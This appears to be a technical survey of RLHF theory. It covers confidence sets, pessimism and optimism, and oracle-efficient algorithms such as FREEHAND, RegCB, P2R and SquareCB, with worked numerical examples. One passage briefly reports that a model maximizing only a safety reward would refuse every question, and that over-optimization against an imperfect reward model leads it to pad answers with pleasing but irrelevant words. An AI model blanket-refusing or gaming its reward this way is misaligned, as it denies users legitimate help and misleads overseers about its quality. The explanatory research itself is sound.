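# Learning from human preferences with regression, likelihood and policy-optimization oracles: pessimism and optimism without explicit confidence sets

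## Preference data, confidence sets and the computations they require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, most often a language model, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule but most people can recognize the better of two attempts. Comparisons cost money, and any finite number of them is consistent with many different preferences. One approach from statistical theory is to keep a confidence set of all the reward functions (ways of scoring outputs) that fit the comparisons tolerably well. The learner then judges a course of action by the lowest score any of these functions gives it if the data are fixed, or by the highest if more data can still come in. Computers can do this for simple families of reward functions, but nobody knows how to search the set efficiently for the families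 used in practice, such as neural networks. Researchers therefore study which theoretical guarantees a learner can keep while using only routine operations, called oracles, such as fitting a reward model or improving a policy against one.

### From comparisons to a policy

A language model randomly samples a response y to a prompt x, so the theory treats it as a policy π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual training procedure, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. Engineers pre-train a language model, have people rank several of its responses to the same prompt, train a reward model on the rankings, and fine-tune the language model against that reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient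 method.

Much of the theory comes from robotics and games, where people compare trajectories, each a sequence of H states and actions. We can model a text response as a trajectory by treating each word as an action. We can also use a simpler model, the contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action.

The link between rewards and human choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to their difference in reward:

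P(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r⋆ is the true reward function. When two responses have equal rewards, labelers split evenly between them. When the rewards differ by 1, labelers prefer the better response about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88%. The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Comparisons therefore can't determine the reward of a single response, no matter how many are collected.

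Given a batch of comparisons and a class of candidate reward functions, the likelihood fit (maximum likelihood estimation, MLE) selects the candidate r̂ that makes the observed choices most probable, that is, the one with the largest log-likelihood

L(r) = Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, winnerᵢ) − r(xᵢ, loserᵢ) ).

Maximizing L is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons, which is how engineers usually train a reward model. Most guarantees also require realizability, the assumption that r⋆ is in the class.

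A policy that simply maximized the fitted reward would put all its probability on one response per prompt. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why practitioners do not want this: a model that maximized a safety reward alone would tend to refuse every question, and a model pushed hard against an imperfect reward learns to pad its answers with pleasing but irrelevant words. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before RLHF:

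J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL strength β sets the price of departure. If the policy may be any distribution over responses, the maximizer has a closed form,

π_r(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

so the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. The formula is exact, but its normalizing constant is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can write out that sum for a language model.

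### An illustration with three responses

In an invented example, one prompt has a baseline response A and two alternatives, B and C. Labelers compared B with A 100 times and preferred B 70 times. They compared C with A only 4 times and preferred C 3 times. With the reward of A fixed at zero and the other two rewards free, the likelihood fit gives B a reward of ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 and C a reward of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

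A learner that acts on the plain fit picks C based on four comparisons. With a KL penalty, it still favors C, but less strongly. If the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3 and β = 1, the closed-form solution assigns A, B and C probabilities of about 16%, 37% and 47%. At β = 0.25, these become about 1%, 27% and 73%.

The fitted rewards hide how differently the two estimates rest on evidence. A confidence set brings this out. It contains every reward function whose log-likelihood comes within a threshold ζ of the best:

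R(D) = { r in the class : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

With ζ = 2, close to the cut-off for an ordinary 95% interval for a single quantity, the reward relative to A ranges over about [0.42, 1.30] for B and about [−1.0, 4.2] for C. These ranges correspond to win rates against A of 60% to 79% for B and 27% to 98% for C. The width of the set, meaning the largest gap between two values it allows for a reward difference, is 0.88 for B against A and 5.2 for C against A.

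| Response | Record against A | Fitted reward | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.30 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | −1.0 | 4.2 |

Pessimism judges each policy by the lowest value that any reward in the confidence set gives it. A pessimistic learner that must settle on one response chooses B, which beats the baseline by at least 0.42 under every reward in the set. Optimism judges by the highest value and chooses C. This is sensible when the learner can ask for more comparisons, because either C turns out to be excellent or the new answers shrink its interval and the learner switches to another response. The plain fit also chooses C here, but only because of these particular numbers. If C had won only 2 of its 4 comparisons, the plain fit would have switched to B, while the top of C's interval would still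 have been about 2.2 and the optimist would have stayed with C.

The intervals in this example are projections of a joint confidence set. The two rewards share a single budget of 2 log-likelihood units, so B and C cannot both be at their lowest values. A pessimistic learner that may randomize can therefore raise its guaranteed margin over A from 0.42 to about 0.44 by choosing C about one time in twenty and B otherwise. This gain is trivial with three responses, but it cannot be found from the separate intervals alone. Finding it requires a search over the joint set for each candidate policy.

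Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism can help when the data are fixed. They construct a problem with four actions and a linear reward in which acting greedily on the plain likelihood fit loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size above one. In the same problem, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They connect the greedy learner's failure to over-optimization, which practitioners observe when the true reward first rises and then falls during training against a learned reward. Because the proof concerns one constructed problem, it shows that the plain fit can fail but not how often it does.

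### Coverage

No method can learn about responses that the data never contain. Coverage, or concentrability, measures this limit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, start from its simplest form, a bound on the ratio of an action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data-collecting policy. In the illustration, 100 of the 104 alternatives shown to labelers were B and 4 were C. The ratio is 1.04 for the policy that always answers B and 26 for the policy that always answers C.

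Single-policy coverage requires this ratio to be moderate only for one good policy, which is a much weaker condition than requiring it for every policy the learner might consider. Pessimism can work under this weaker condition because it lowers the estimated value of policies that the data cover poorly, so errors in those estimates do little harm. A learner that uses the fitted model without this correction can be misled, because among many poorly covered responses some will look better than they are.

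The ratios multiply across steps, so a bound of C at each step can grow to C^H for a trajectory of H steps. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes a reward at every step, methods that estimate values state by state can avoid it, but avoiding it is harder in preference learning.

### The max-min problem

The reference statement of pessimism for general reward classes comes from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, receives a fixed set of N comparisons between trajectories. It computes the likelihood fit, forms the confidence set R(D) as above, and returns the policy

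π̂ = argmax over π of min over r in R(D) of { J(π; r) − E_ref[ r ] },

where J(π; r) is the expected reward of π under r, with no KL penalty, and E_ref[ r ] is the expected reward of a fixed reference distribution. The subtraction is there because comparisons reveal only differences. Without it, the inner minimum could lower a policy's value by shifting all rewards down together, which has nothing to do with evidence. In the illustration the reference is A, and the quantity in braces is a policy's margin over A.

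To state the guarantee, let Δ_r(τ, τ′) = r(τ) − r(τ′) be the reward difference between two trajectories under r. The coverage coefficient compares the error of Δ_r where it matters with its error on the data:

C_r = sup over r of E[ Δ_r⋆ − Δ_r ] / √( E_data[ (Δ_r⋆ − Δ_r)² ] ),

where the numerator draws τ from the target policy and τ′ from the reference, and the coefficient is zero if the ratio is never positive. Under realizability and bounded rewards, with probability at least 1 − δ,

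J(target) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c · C_r² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / N ).

Here c is a constant and 𝒩 is the bracketing number, roughly the number of meaningfully different reward functions in the class. For linear rewards with d features, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d. To come within ε of the target, FREEHAND needs a number of comparisons proportional to C_r² κ² log(𝒩/δ) / ε².

If the threshold ζ is set to a constant times log(𝒩/δ), then with high probability the true reward belongs to R(D), and every other member of R(D) predicts reward differences almost as well as the true reward does on pairs like those in the data. When R(D) contains the true reward, no policy's pessimistic margin can exceed its true margin. FREEHAND picks the policy with the largest pessimistic margin, so its true margin is at least the target's pessimistic margin. Its loss relative to the target is therefore at most the gap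 between the target's true and pessimistic margins, and errors about other policies don't affect this bound. If the fitted rewards in the illustration were the true ones, the loss relative to B would be at most 0.85 − 0.42 = 0.43, while the bound for C would be a weaker 1.10 + 1.0 = 2.1.

If the learner uses the data-collecting distribution as the reference, C_r is zero when the target is that same distribution, so with high probability the returned policy is no worse than the one that produced the data. For any target, C_r is at most the square root of the largest trajectory-level ratio between the target and the data. It can be much smaller when evidence about one trajectory also informs the rewards of others, as it does with linear rewards. In the illustration, each response has its own free reward, so evidence does not carry over, and C_r is √26 ≈ 5.1 for C and 1.02 for B.

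The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. For the Bradley-Terry model, it grows exponentially with the largest reward. If rewards range up to 5, κ is about 150, and the sample size depends on its square. When one response is far better than another, labelers almost always agree, so more labels add little information about the size of the gap. This is also why C's interval extends so far upward.

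The dependence on whole trajectories is inherent to the problem, as Zhan and colleagues prove with an example. A task has two steps and two actions, a and b. The data contain only the sequences ab and ba, in equal shares, so each action appears half the time at each step and step-by-step coverage is excellent. One possible reward function gives 1 for every a, and the other gives 1 for every b. Both recorded sequences earn exactly 1 under either function, so labelers choose between them at random in both cases, and no number of answers can reveal which function is correct. Yet aa is best under the first function and bb under the second, and any policy's losses under the two functions add up to 2. A second lower bound shows that the loss must grow at least as √((C − 1)/N) when the trajectory-level ratio is C and N is large, which nearly matches FREEHAND's guarantee. If a text response counts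 as a trajectory, the data must contain responses comparable to those the target policy would write, and covering every word in every position is of little use without them.

Pessimism is not always necessary. Zhan and colleagues show that a greedy policy on the fitted model, without pessimism, also succeeds when labelers compare single actions at a given state and the best action beats the others by a margin in most states. This approach needs broader data. The natural sufficient condition is that one of the two compared actions ranges over all available actions, not just those the target policy would choose.

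FREEHAND does not come with a method for computing its solution. Its inner step is to find the reward function that minimizes the policy's margin subject to a constraint on the likelihood. A general class of reward functions, such as neural networks, has no convexity or other structure that would let an algorithm find the true minimum. The answer also changes with every policy considered in the outer maximization, so the search must start again each time.

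Zhan and colleagues call this step "computationally hard in general". They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor likelihood and running gradient steps on the policy and the reward together. They prove nothing about this variant, but expect it to work based on experience from standard offline reinforcement learning. If the dynamics of the environment are also unknown, the algorithm needs another confidence set for them and another minimization inside the first. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judge both versions of the algorithm intractable for general classes.

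Other uses of the confidence set run into the same obstacle. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Pace and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in place of the inner minimum, but the penalty is the width of the set, and computing a width means finding the two members that disagree most. Optimism fares no better. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), choosing the most optimistic policy can require maximizing a convex function even when the environment has a finite table of states and known dynamics, and that problem is NP-hard in general. (Minimizing a convex function is easy, since every downhill path leads to the bottom; its maxima sit at corners of the feasible region, of which there may be exponentially many.)

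Statistical theory still relies on confidence sets. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) defines one main form of pessimism as choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance over a confidence set. *OPRIDE* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which comparisons to request. Its analysis forms a confidence set around the likelihood fit, and the learner asks people about the pair of policies whose values vary most across that set.

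### Oracles

An oracle is a subroutine that an algorithm may call to solve a specified computational problem. Only the calls count toward the algorithm's complexity, not the computation inside them. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes polynomially many calls and does a polynomial amount of other computation. In practice, engineers routinely train neural networks with good results, even though the optimization problem is hard in the worst case, so reducing a new problem to a modest number of training runs is real progress. This argument is stronger for some oracles than for others.

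| Oracle | What it returns | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Offline regression oracle | The function in a class with the smallest squared error on a finished batch of data | Training a model to predict numerical ratings |
| Online regression oracle | A prediction for each new example before its label arrives, with small total error even if earlier results influence which examples come next | A forecasting model that updates after every observation |
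| Likelihood oracle | The reward function in a class that makes the observed comparisons most probable | Training a reward model on human preferences |
| Policy-optimization oracle | A policy that is nearly best for a given reward function, or a better policy than the current one | A full PPO run, or one policy-gradient step |
| Sampling oracle | A response drawn from a given language model for a given prompt | Generating an answer to a prompt |

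A modified fit is a regression or likelihood fit whose objective includes an extra term for optimism or pessimism. The term can look like a small change to the loss function in code, but assuming that the modified fit can be solved is stronger than assuming the plain fit can be, because a procedure that minimizes prediction error well may not do as well once the term is added.

Policy-optimization oracles also differ in strength. Xiong and colleagues define a policy improvement oracle that returns the exact closed-form solution of the KL-regularized problem for any reward function, which is a much stronger guarantee than a single policy-gradient step provides. They call this oracle information-theoretical and treat its practical approximation separately.

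FREEHAND needs one call to a likelihood oracle to find r̂. It must then search the set for a worst-case reward and find the policy that does best against it, and none of the oracles in the table performs this step. Researchers have taken five approaches to closing that gap. The first computes upper and lower confidence bounds by calling a regression or likelihood oracle repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues derive explicit bounds for linear rewards, and the repeated calls extend these to richer classes. The second perturbs the data or the fitted model at random and acts on the result, so that the randomness serves the purpose of optimism. The third modifies the fit by building optimism or pessimism into the training objective. VPO takes this approach, and the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it with guarantees for linear rewards. The fourth,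 which includes Kang and Oh's algorithm, alternates between fitting a reward unfavorable to the current policy and improving the policy against that reward. The fifth keeps the ordinary likelihood fit and regularizes the policy, chiefly with the KL penalty, to protect against the fit's errors.

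## Computing confidence bounds with repeated regression or likelihood fits

For many purposes, a learner can use a confidence set without listing its members, because it needs only the highest and lowest reward that any function in the set gives a response. It can find both with an ordinary training routine by adding an artificial data point to the training data and adjusting that point's weight. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for a classifier that must decide which labels are worth requesting. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) simplified it for contextual bandits. Both papers use numerical feedback and a regression oracle, so the method needs a small adaptation for comparisons.

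### The binary search

Suppose the learner has a history of contexts, actions and observed rewards between 0 and 1. Let R(f) be the total squared error of a function f on this history. The confidence set contains every f whose error is within ζ of the smallest possible error. Foster and colleagues find the highest prediction that any function in the set makes for a context x and an action a as follows.

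1. Fit the history as usual and record the smallest error.
2. Add one artificial example at (x, a) with the label 2, which lies above any possible reward, and give it a weight w. The refit now minimizes R(f) + (w/2)·(f(x, a) − 2)².
3. Measure the error of the refitted function on the real history alone. If it has risen by less than ζ, increase w. If it has risen by ζ or more, decrease w.
4. Keep halving the range of possible weights until the predictions at its two ends differ by no more than a chosen precision α.

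For the lowest prediction, the artificial label is −1. The learner stores the history and the threshold instead of the confidence set, and runs a new search whenever it needs a bound.

The search relies on a monotonicity property that Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove in an extended version of their paper. Let d(f) be the squared distance between f(x, a) and the artificial label. Let f be the best fit at weight w and f′ the best fit at a larger weight w′. At its own weight, each has a total loss no higher than the other's, and adding these two inequalities gives (w′ − w)·(d(f′) − d(f)) ≤ 0. For any class of functions, a larger weight therefore never moves the prediction away from the artificial label or improves the fit to the real data.

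The search is guaranteed to find the right function if the function class is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two members is also a member. Foster and colleagues define φ(z) as the smallest error on the real data among functions that predict z at the chosen point. When the class is convex, so is φ, and each refit predicts the z that minimizes φ(z) + (w/2)·(2 − z)². As w grows, this z increases continuously, and it reaches the upper confidence bound when φ has risen by exactly ζ. The search takes at most log₂((2 − z₀)³/α²) halvings, where z₀ is the prediction of the plain fit. For a precision of 0.01, that is at most 17, however much data there is.

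Without convexity, the prediction can jump as w increases. For example, suppose a class has three functions that predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the chosen point, and their errors exceed the minimum by 0, 1.9 and 3. With ζ = 2, the correct upper bound is 0.5. But the refit returns the first function when w/2 is below about 1.48 and the third when it is above that, so it never returns the second.

The original algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which they analyze for finite classes, handles such jumps by changing the artificial label as well as its weight. In the example, a label of 0.5 with a large enough weight selects the second function. The guarantee is looser, because the returned value is at least the true upper bound but may be as high as the upper bound for a set with four times the threshold, plus a tolerance. The algorithm also needs more oracle calls. Foster and colleagues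 report that this technique needs O(1/α) calls, compared with O(log(1/α)) for their own search on convex classes.

Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks is generally not another network of the same size. The logarithmic count therefore doesn't apply to the reward models used for language models.

In their extended version, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replace the binary search over a single weight so that a function ruled out by the data in one round stays ruled out. Every function in the set must therefore satisfy the error constraints of all earlier rounds. The new method gives each constraint its own weight, combines the constraints into one regression problem, and raises the weights of those that the solution violates. This saves many labels when the best option leads by a clear margin, but it requires a convex class, and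 the number of regression calls per bound grows with the fourth power of the inverse precision.

### Evidence from contextual bandits

Foster and colleagues use the search in two versions of an algorithm they call RegCB. The optimistic version chooses the action with the highest upper bound. The elimination version chooses at random among all actions whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound. Both versions update the data used for the confidence set only when the number of rounds has doubled, but they still compute new bounds for each context.

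The elimination version's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) grows in proportion to √(T · L · log|F|) over T rounds for a class of |F| functions. The coefficient L limits how far a function's error at any single point can exceed its average error on the best actions. Without such a limit, both versions can fail badly. For any N, Foster and colleagues construct a class of N + 1 functions on which the regret is close to N when T is large enough. Their result holds however the learner computes its confidence bounds, so the failure comes from acting on those bounds.

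They also tested RegCB on 18 datasets, using linear models and boosted regression trees. In the aggregate comparison, RegCB with trees beat both ε-greedy, which occasionally tries a random action, and a method with optimal worst-case regret. It sometimes lost to a bootstrap method, usually by a small amount. The width of the chosen action's interval shrank roughly as T^(−1/3) on a letter-recognition dataset, and roughly as T^(−1/2) on a noisy version of that dataset and on a Yahoo ranking dataset. This suggests that the pathological cases are uncommon.

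These experiments are weaker evidence for the binary search itself. With trees, Foster and colleagues kept the tree structure fixed between updates and re-optimized only the leaf values. That problem has a closed-form solution, so they didn't need to run the full search. They also tuned ζ separately for each dataset instead of using the value from the theory.

### Artificial comparisons

With human preferences, the artificial example is a comparison. To lower the reward of response C relative to A, the learner adds w artificial comparisons in which A beats C and runs the likelihood fit again. It then checks how far the log-likelihood of the real comparisons has fallen. The monotonicity argument still applies because it needs only a loss on the data plus a weighted extra loss. Foster and colleagues' result on the number of oracle calls is for squared error, so a likelihood oracle would need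 its own proof.

In the three-response example from the previous section, C won 3 of its 4 comparisons with A, so its fitted reward after w artificial losses is ln(3/(1 + w)). The threshold is ζ = 2, and the search below starts with weights between 0 and 16.

| Artificial losses of C | Fitted reward of C | Fall in log-likelihood | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.10 | 2.20 | Decrease |
| 4 | −0.51 | 1.16 | Increase |
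| 6 | −0.85 | 1.72 | Increase |
| 7 | −0.98 | 1.97 | Increase |
| 7.5 | −1.04 | 2.08 | Decrease |
| 7.25 | −1.01 | 2.03 | Decrease |

Adding about 7.2 artificial losses lowers C's fitted reward by 2.1, to −1.0, the lower end of its interval. (A fractional loss is a comparison with a fractional weight.) B has 100 real comparisons, and reaching the lower end of its interval takes about 16 artificial losses, which lower its reward by only 0.43. Reaching the upper end of C's interval takes about 63 artificial wins, because each additional win raises its reward only slightly once the model already predicts that C nearly always wins.

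### Asking people only when the width is large

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use widths to decide when a person's judgment is necessary. Their Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R) sits between the human labelers and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. It begins by recording one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy, which serves as a fixed baseline. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R computes the width of the confidence set for the difference between τ and τ₀:

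width(τ) = max over r, r′ in the set of [ r(τ) − r(τ₀) ] − [ r′(τ) − r′(τ₀) ].

If the width is below a tolerance 2ε₀, all the remaining reward functions give nearly the same difference, and P2R returns any one of these values. Otherwise, it asks people to compare τ with τ₀ many times and uses the known link function to convert τ's share of wins into a reward difference. It then removes every reward function that fits the accumulated differences poorly. In the three-response example, with A as the baseline and a tolerance of 1, P2R would return a difference for B without asking anyone, because B's width is 0.88, but it would ask people to compare C with A, because C's width is 5.2.

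The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards. Wang and colleagues show that this is a mild requirement: with a finite table of states, any standard algorithm tolerates errors of order ε/H when it aims to come within ε of the best policy over H steps. If g is the error it tolerates, P2R needs no more interaction with the environment than the algorithm would need with true rewards, and the number of human comparisons grows as

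d² κ² / g²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is the inverse of the link function's smallest slope, as before, and d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input can still surprise a learner who knows the approximate values of all the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is roughly the number of features. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many trajectories the learning algorithm requests, so a long training run need not mean more work for the labelers. The factor κ² remains as serious a cost as it is for FREEHAND.

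The width test requires the largest and smallest values of r(τ) − r(τ₀) over the confidence set. Since r and r′ vary independently, the width is the difference between these two values. For a convex class, two binary searches would find them, one for each value. P2R defines the set by a limit on the total squared error over all recorded differences. This total can only grow as data arrive, so a reward function that satisfies the latest constraint also satisfies all the earlier ones, and each search has to handle only one constraint.

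P2R saves human effort but requires more computation. The interface must run the width test for every new trajectory that the learning algorithm visits, including those for which it does not query a human.

### Widths as bonuses and penalties

Widths can also enter the reward directly. An optimistic learner adds a bonus that grows with the width, and a pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty. Linear rewards need no search at all. Suppose the reward is θ · φ(x, y) for a known feature vector φ. Zhu and colleagues, whose explicit bounds the previous section mentioned, average the outer products of the feature differences between compared responses and obtain a matrix Σ, to which they add a small multiple of the identity. The confidence set is then an ellipsoid around the likelihood fit θ̂. For a policy whose average features differ from those of a reference by v, the lowest margin in the set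 is

v · θ̂ − b · √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v ),

where the radius b shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The square root is large when the data say little about the direction v.

If B and C each have their own feature in the three-response example, and we ignore the added identity matrix, the square root equals the coverage coefficient from the previous section. This is 1.02 for B and 5.1 for C, so the formula gives C a penalty five times as large as B's. The likelihood intervals differ somewhat more, by a factor of 5.9, because the log-likelihood is not quadratic far from its peak.

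Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, extend this kind of penalty to general reward classes. They define the width of a class G at a response through

D²(x, y) = sup over g, h in G of ( g(x, y) − h(x, y) )² / E_ref[ (g − h)² ],

where the denominator averages over data from the reference policy. The ratio is large if two functions can agree on typical data and still disagree about this response. For linear rewards it reduces to φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, with Σ now the average outer product of the features themselves. For a finite table, it is the inverse of the probability that the data contain the entry. Their algorithm fits ratings by least squares, subtracts b · D(x, y) from the fitted reward, and computes the best KL-regularized policy for the result.

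It needs a number of samples proportional to D²_π⋆ · log 𝒩 / (β ε), where D²_π⋆ is the average of D² under the optimal policy, 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class and β is the KL strength. This bound requires only single-policy coverage and grows as 1/ε, whereas FREEHAND's grows as 1/ε². The two rates are not entirely comparable, because the loss here includes the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues also extend their analysis from numerical ratings to comparisons. For neural networks, they point to heuristics for approximating D², but the guarantee doesn't cover these heuristics.

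*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same kind of penalty with a different regularizer, forward KL. This regularizer, KL(π_ref ‖ π), mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy gives. With numerical ratings, the paper again obtains a sample size that grows as 1/ε under single-policy coverage.

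Their description of the computation is explicit about what the penalty requires. The main algorithm assumes one oracle for least-squares regression and another for "bonus evaluation", meaning a subroutine that returns the width at any given point. If the distribution of contexts is unknown, they estimate the width on a separate part of the data:

D̂²(x, y) = sup over g, h in G of ( g(x, y) − h(x, y) )² / ( average of (g − h)² on the data + λ ),

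where λ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. For a general class, evaluating this expression calls for a supremum oracle, which searches over pairs of functions. They give closed forms for linear and tabular classes that make this oracle unnecessary.

The binary search can replace the supremum oracle when the class is convex. A valid penalty only has to bound the distance between the fitted reward ḡ and the true reward at the given point, so one member of the pair can stay fixed at ḡ. The learner labels every data point with ḡ's own prediction, adds an artificial example at (x, y), and searches for the weight at which the average squared distance from ḡ reaches the threshold. The largest deviation it finds never exceeds the corresponding penalty based on D̂, so the sample guarantee still holds. The strongest argument for the approach is that a regression oracle alone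 supports a pessimistic method for any convex class, including those with no known formula for the width.

### One response at a time

Each search gives a bound for one response relative to a baseline. This is practical for Foster and colleagues because their learner chooses from a short list of actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. An optimistic learner would have to find the response with the highest upper bound among all of them, which the search does not do. A pessimistic learner could consider only the responses it samples during training, but it would still need several complete refits of the reward model for each one.

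Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that both of their exact methods are too slow for larger problems. Their experiments instead estimate how much the prediction would change if the model received a small update on the artificial example. For the linear models they use, this shortcut takes about as long as an ordinary prediction. On a collection of Reuters news articles, the resulting learner made a sixteenth as many label queries as a passive learner and reached a lower test cost. The shortcut is not guaranteed to match the true bounds, so the result is stronger evidence for using confidence ranges than for the exact search.

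Bounds on single responses can also make a policy look worse than it would be under any reward function in the set. For a policy that chooses B and C half the time each, averaging their separate lower bounds gives (0.42 − 1.0)/2 = −0.29. But no reward function in the set gives both B and C their lowest values. The one that is worst for this policy gives B a margin of 0.76 and C a margin of −0.95, so the policy's true worst case is about −0.10.

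The gap widens as a policy spreads over more responses or prompts. If M responses have unrelated rewards and equal amounts of data, and the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, the pointwise penalty for choosing uniformly among them is √M times the penalty under the worst single reward, or ten times as large with 100 responses. Zhu and colleagues' linear formula avoids this because it averages the features before computing the penalty. Zhao and colleagues still prove single-policy guarantees with pointwise penalties in both of their papers, but the excess penalty can make a learner reject policies that the data support.

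A learner could directly lower its estimate of a policy's average reward by adding a batch of artificial examples drawn from that policy. But it would then need a new search for every policy it considers, which brings back the inner minimization that FREEHAND leaves unsolved.

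## Randomizing around fitted models instead of computing confidence bounds

A learner that can gather more data only needs to try each response often enough to detect when its reward model has badly underrated it. It can do this with an ordinary fitted model and a well-chosen amount of randomness, without searching for confidence bounds on how good each response could be. The learner can draw its response at random, with probabilities that depend on the predicted rewards, or add noise to the reward model and choose the best response under the noisy version.

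### Inverse-gap weighting

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, randomize the response. Their algorithm, SquareCB, handles contextual bandits with numerical rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, an online regression oracle predicts a reward r̂(a) for each of the K available responses. If b is the response with the highest prediction, every other response a gets the probability

p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ · ( r̂(b) − r̂(a) ) ),

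and b gets the rest. The learner draws a response, observes its reward and passes the result to the oracle. This rule, inverse-gap weighting, goes back to work by Abe and Long in 1999 on linear models. A larger γ makes the learner greedier.

In the three-response example from the first section, each response's estimated win rate against A can serve as its predicted reward.

| Response | Predicted reward | Probability at γ = 20 | Probability at γ = 200 |
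|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| B | 0.70 | 25% | 7.7% |
| C | 0.75 | 62.5% | 90.4% |

The formula contains no measure of uncertainty, but it still limits the harm from wrong predictions. Suppose the oracle underestimates the best response by e and ranks it g below the leader. The best response is then worth e − g more than the leader's predicted reward. For any probability p above zero,

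e ≤ (γ/4) · p · e² + 1/(γp),

and inverse-gap weighting sets 1/(γp) equal to K/γ + g. So e − g is at most K/γ + (γ/4) · p · e². The last term is proportional to the squared error that the oracle should expect to make on this response, so a costly mistake also shows up in the oracle's own error. Trying responses with lower predictions costs less than another K/γ in predicted reward. After accounting for the remaining errors, Foster and Rakhlin show that in every round

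expected loss ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared error of the prediction),

whatever the true rewards are. If B's true reward were 0.90 instead of 0.70, for example, a learner with γ = 200 would lose about 0.14 per round, and the bound would be 0.18.

Let Reg_Sq(T) be a limit on how far the oracle's total squared error over T rounds can exceed that of the best function in the class. Adding up the inequality over all rounds and choosing γ to balance its two terms gives a regret proportional to

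√( K · T · Reg_Sq(T) ).

For a finite class F, some oracles keep Reg_Sq(T) below 2 log|F|. SquareCB's regret then grows as √(KT log|F|), which is the best possible rate for general finite classes. On the class of N + 1 functions from the previous section, where RegCB's regret is nearly N, SquareCB's regret depends on N only through √(log N).

Confidence bounds keep one advantage when the rewards are linear and the best response always leads by a fixed margin, because the regret of optimistic methods then grows only logarithmically with T. Foster and Rakhlin prove that no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret for rich classes in general. They construct a class of at most √(2T) functions with two actions, where the better action always leads by 1/4, and show that every algorithm has regret of at least √T/16 on some problem in the class.

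### Choosing a pair of responses

When the feedback is a comparison, the learner has to choose two responses. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues study this problem without assuming that each response has a reward. Labelers may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no single response is best. Some randomized policy, which Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, still beats or ties every other policy. They give an inefficient algorithm with optimal regret and an efficient one whose regret grows as T^(2/3).

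*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm with a √T regret rate. It describes preferences by margins, M(a, b) = 2 · P(a beats b) − 1. An online regression oracle with squared loss predicts the margin for every pair of responses. Realizability means that the oracle's function class contains the true margin function, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

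Best-response regret measures how much the learner loses to a hypothetical opponent who knows the true margins and the distribution from which the learner draws its pair of responses, but not the actual draw. In each round, the opponent picks the strongest response against that distribution, and the learner's loss is the average margin by which this response beats the learner's two responses. If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a learner that always gives the same response loses every round, so it has to randomize. If the three margins are equal, a learner that draws A, B and C with equal probability loses nothing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the opponent always picks the response with the highest reward.

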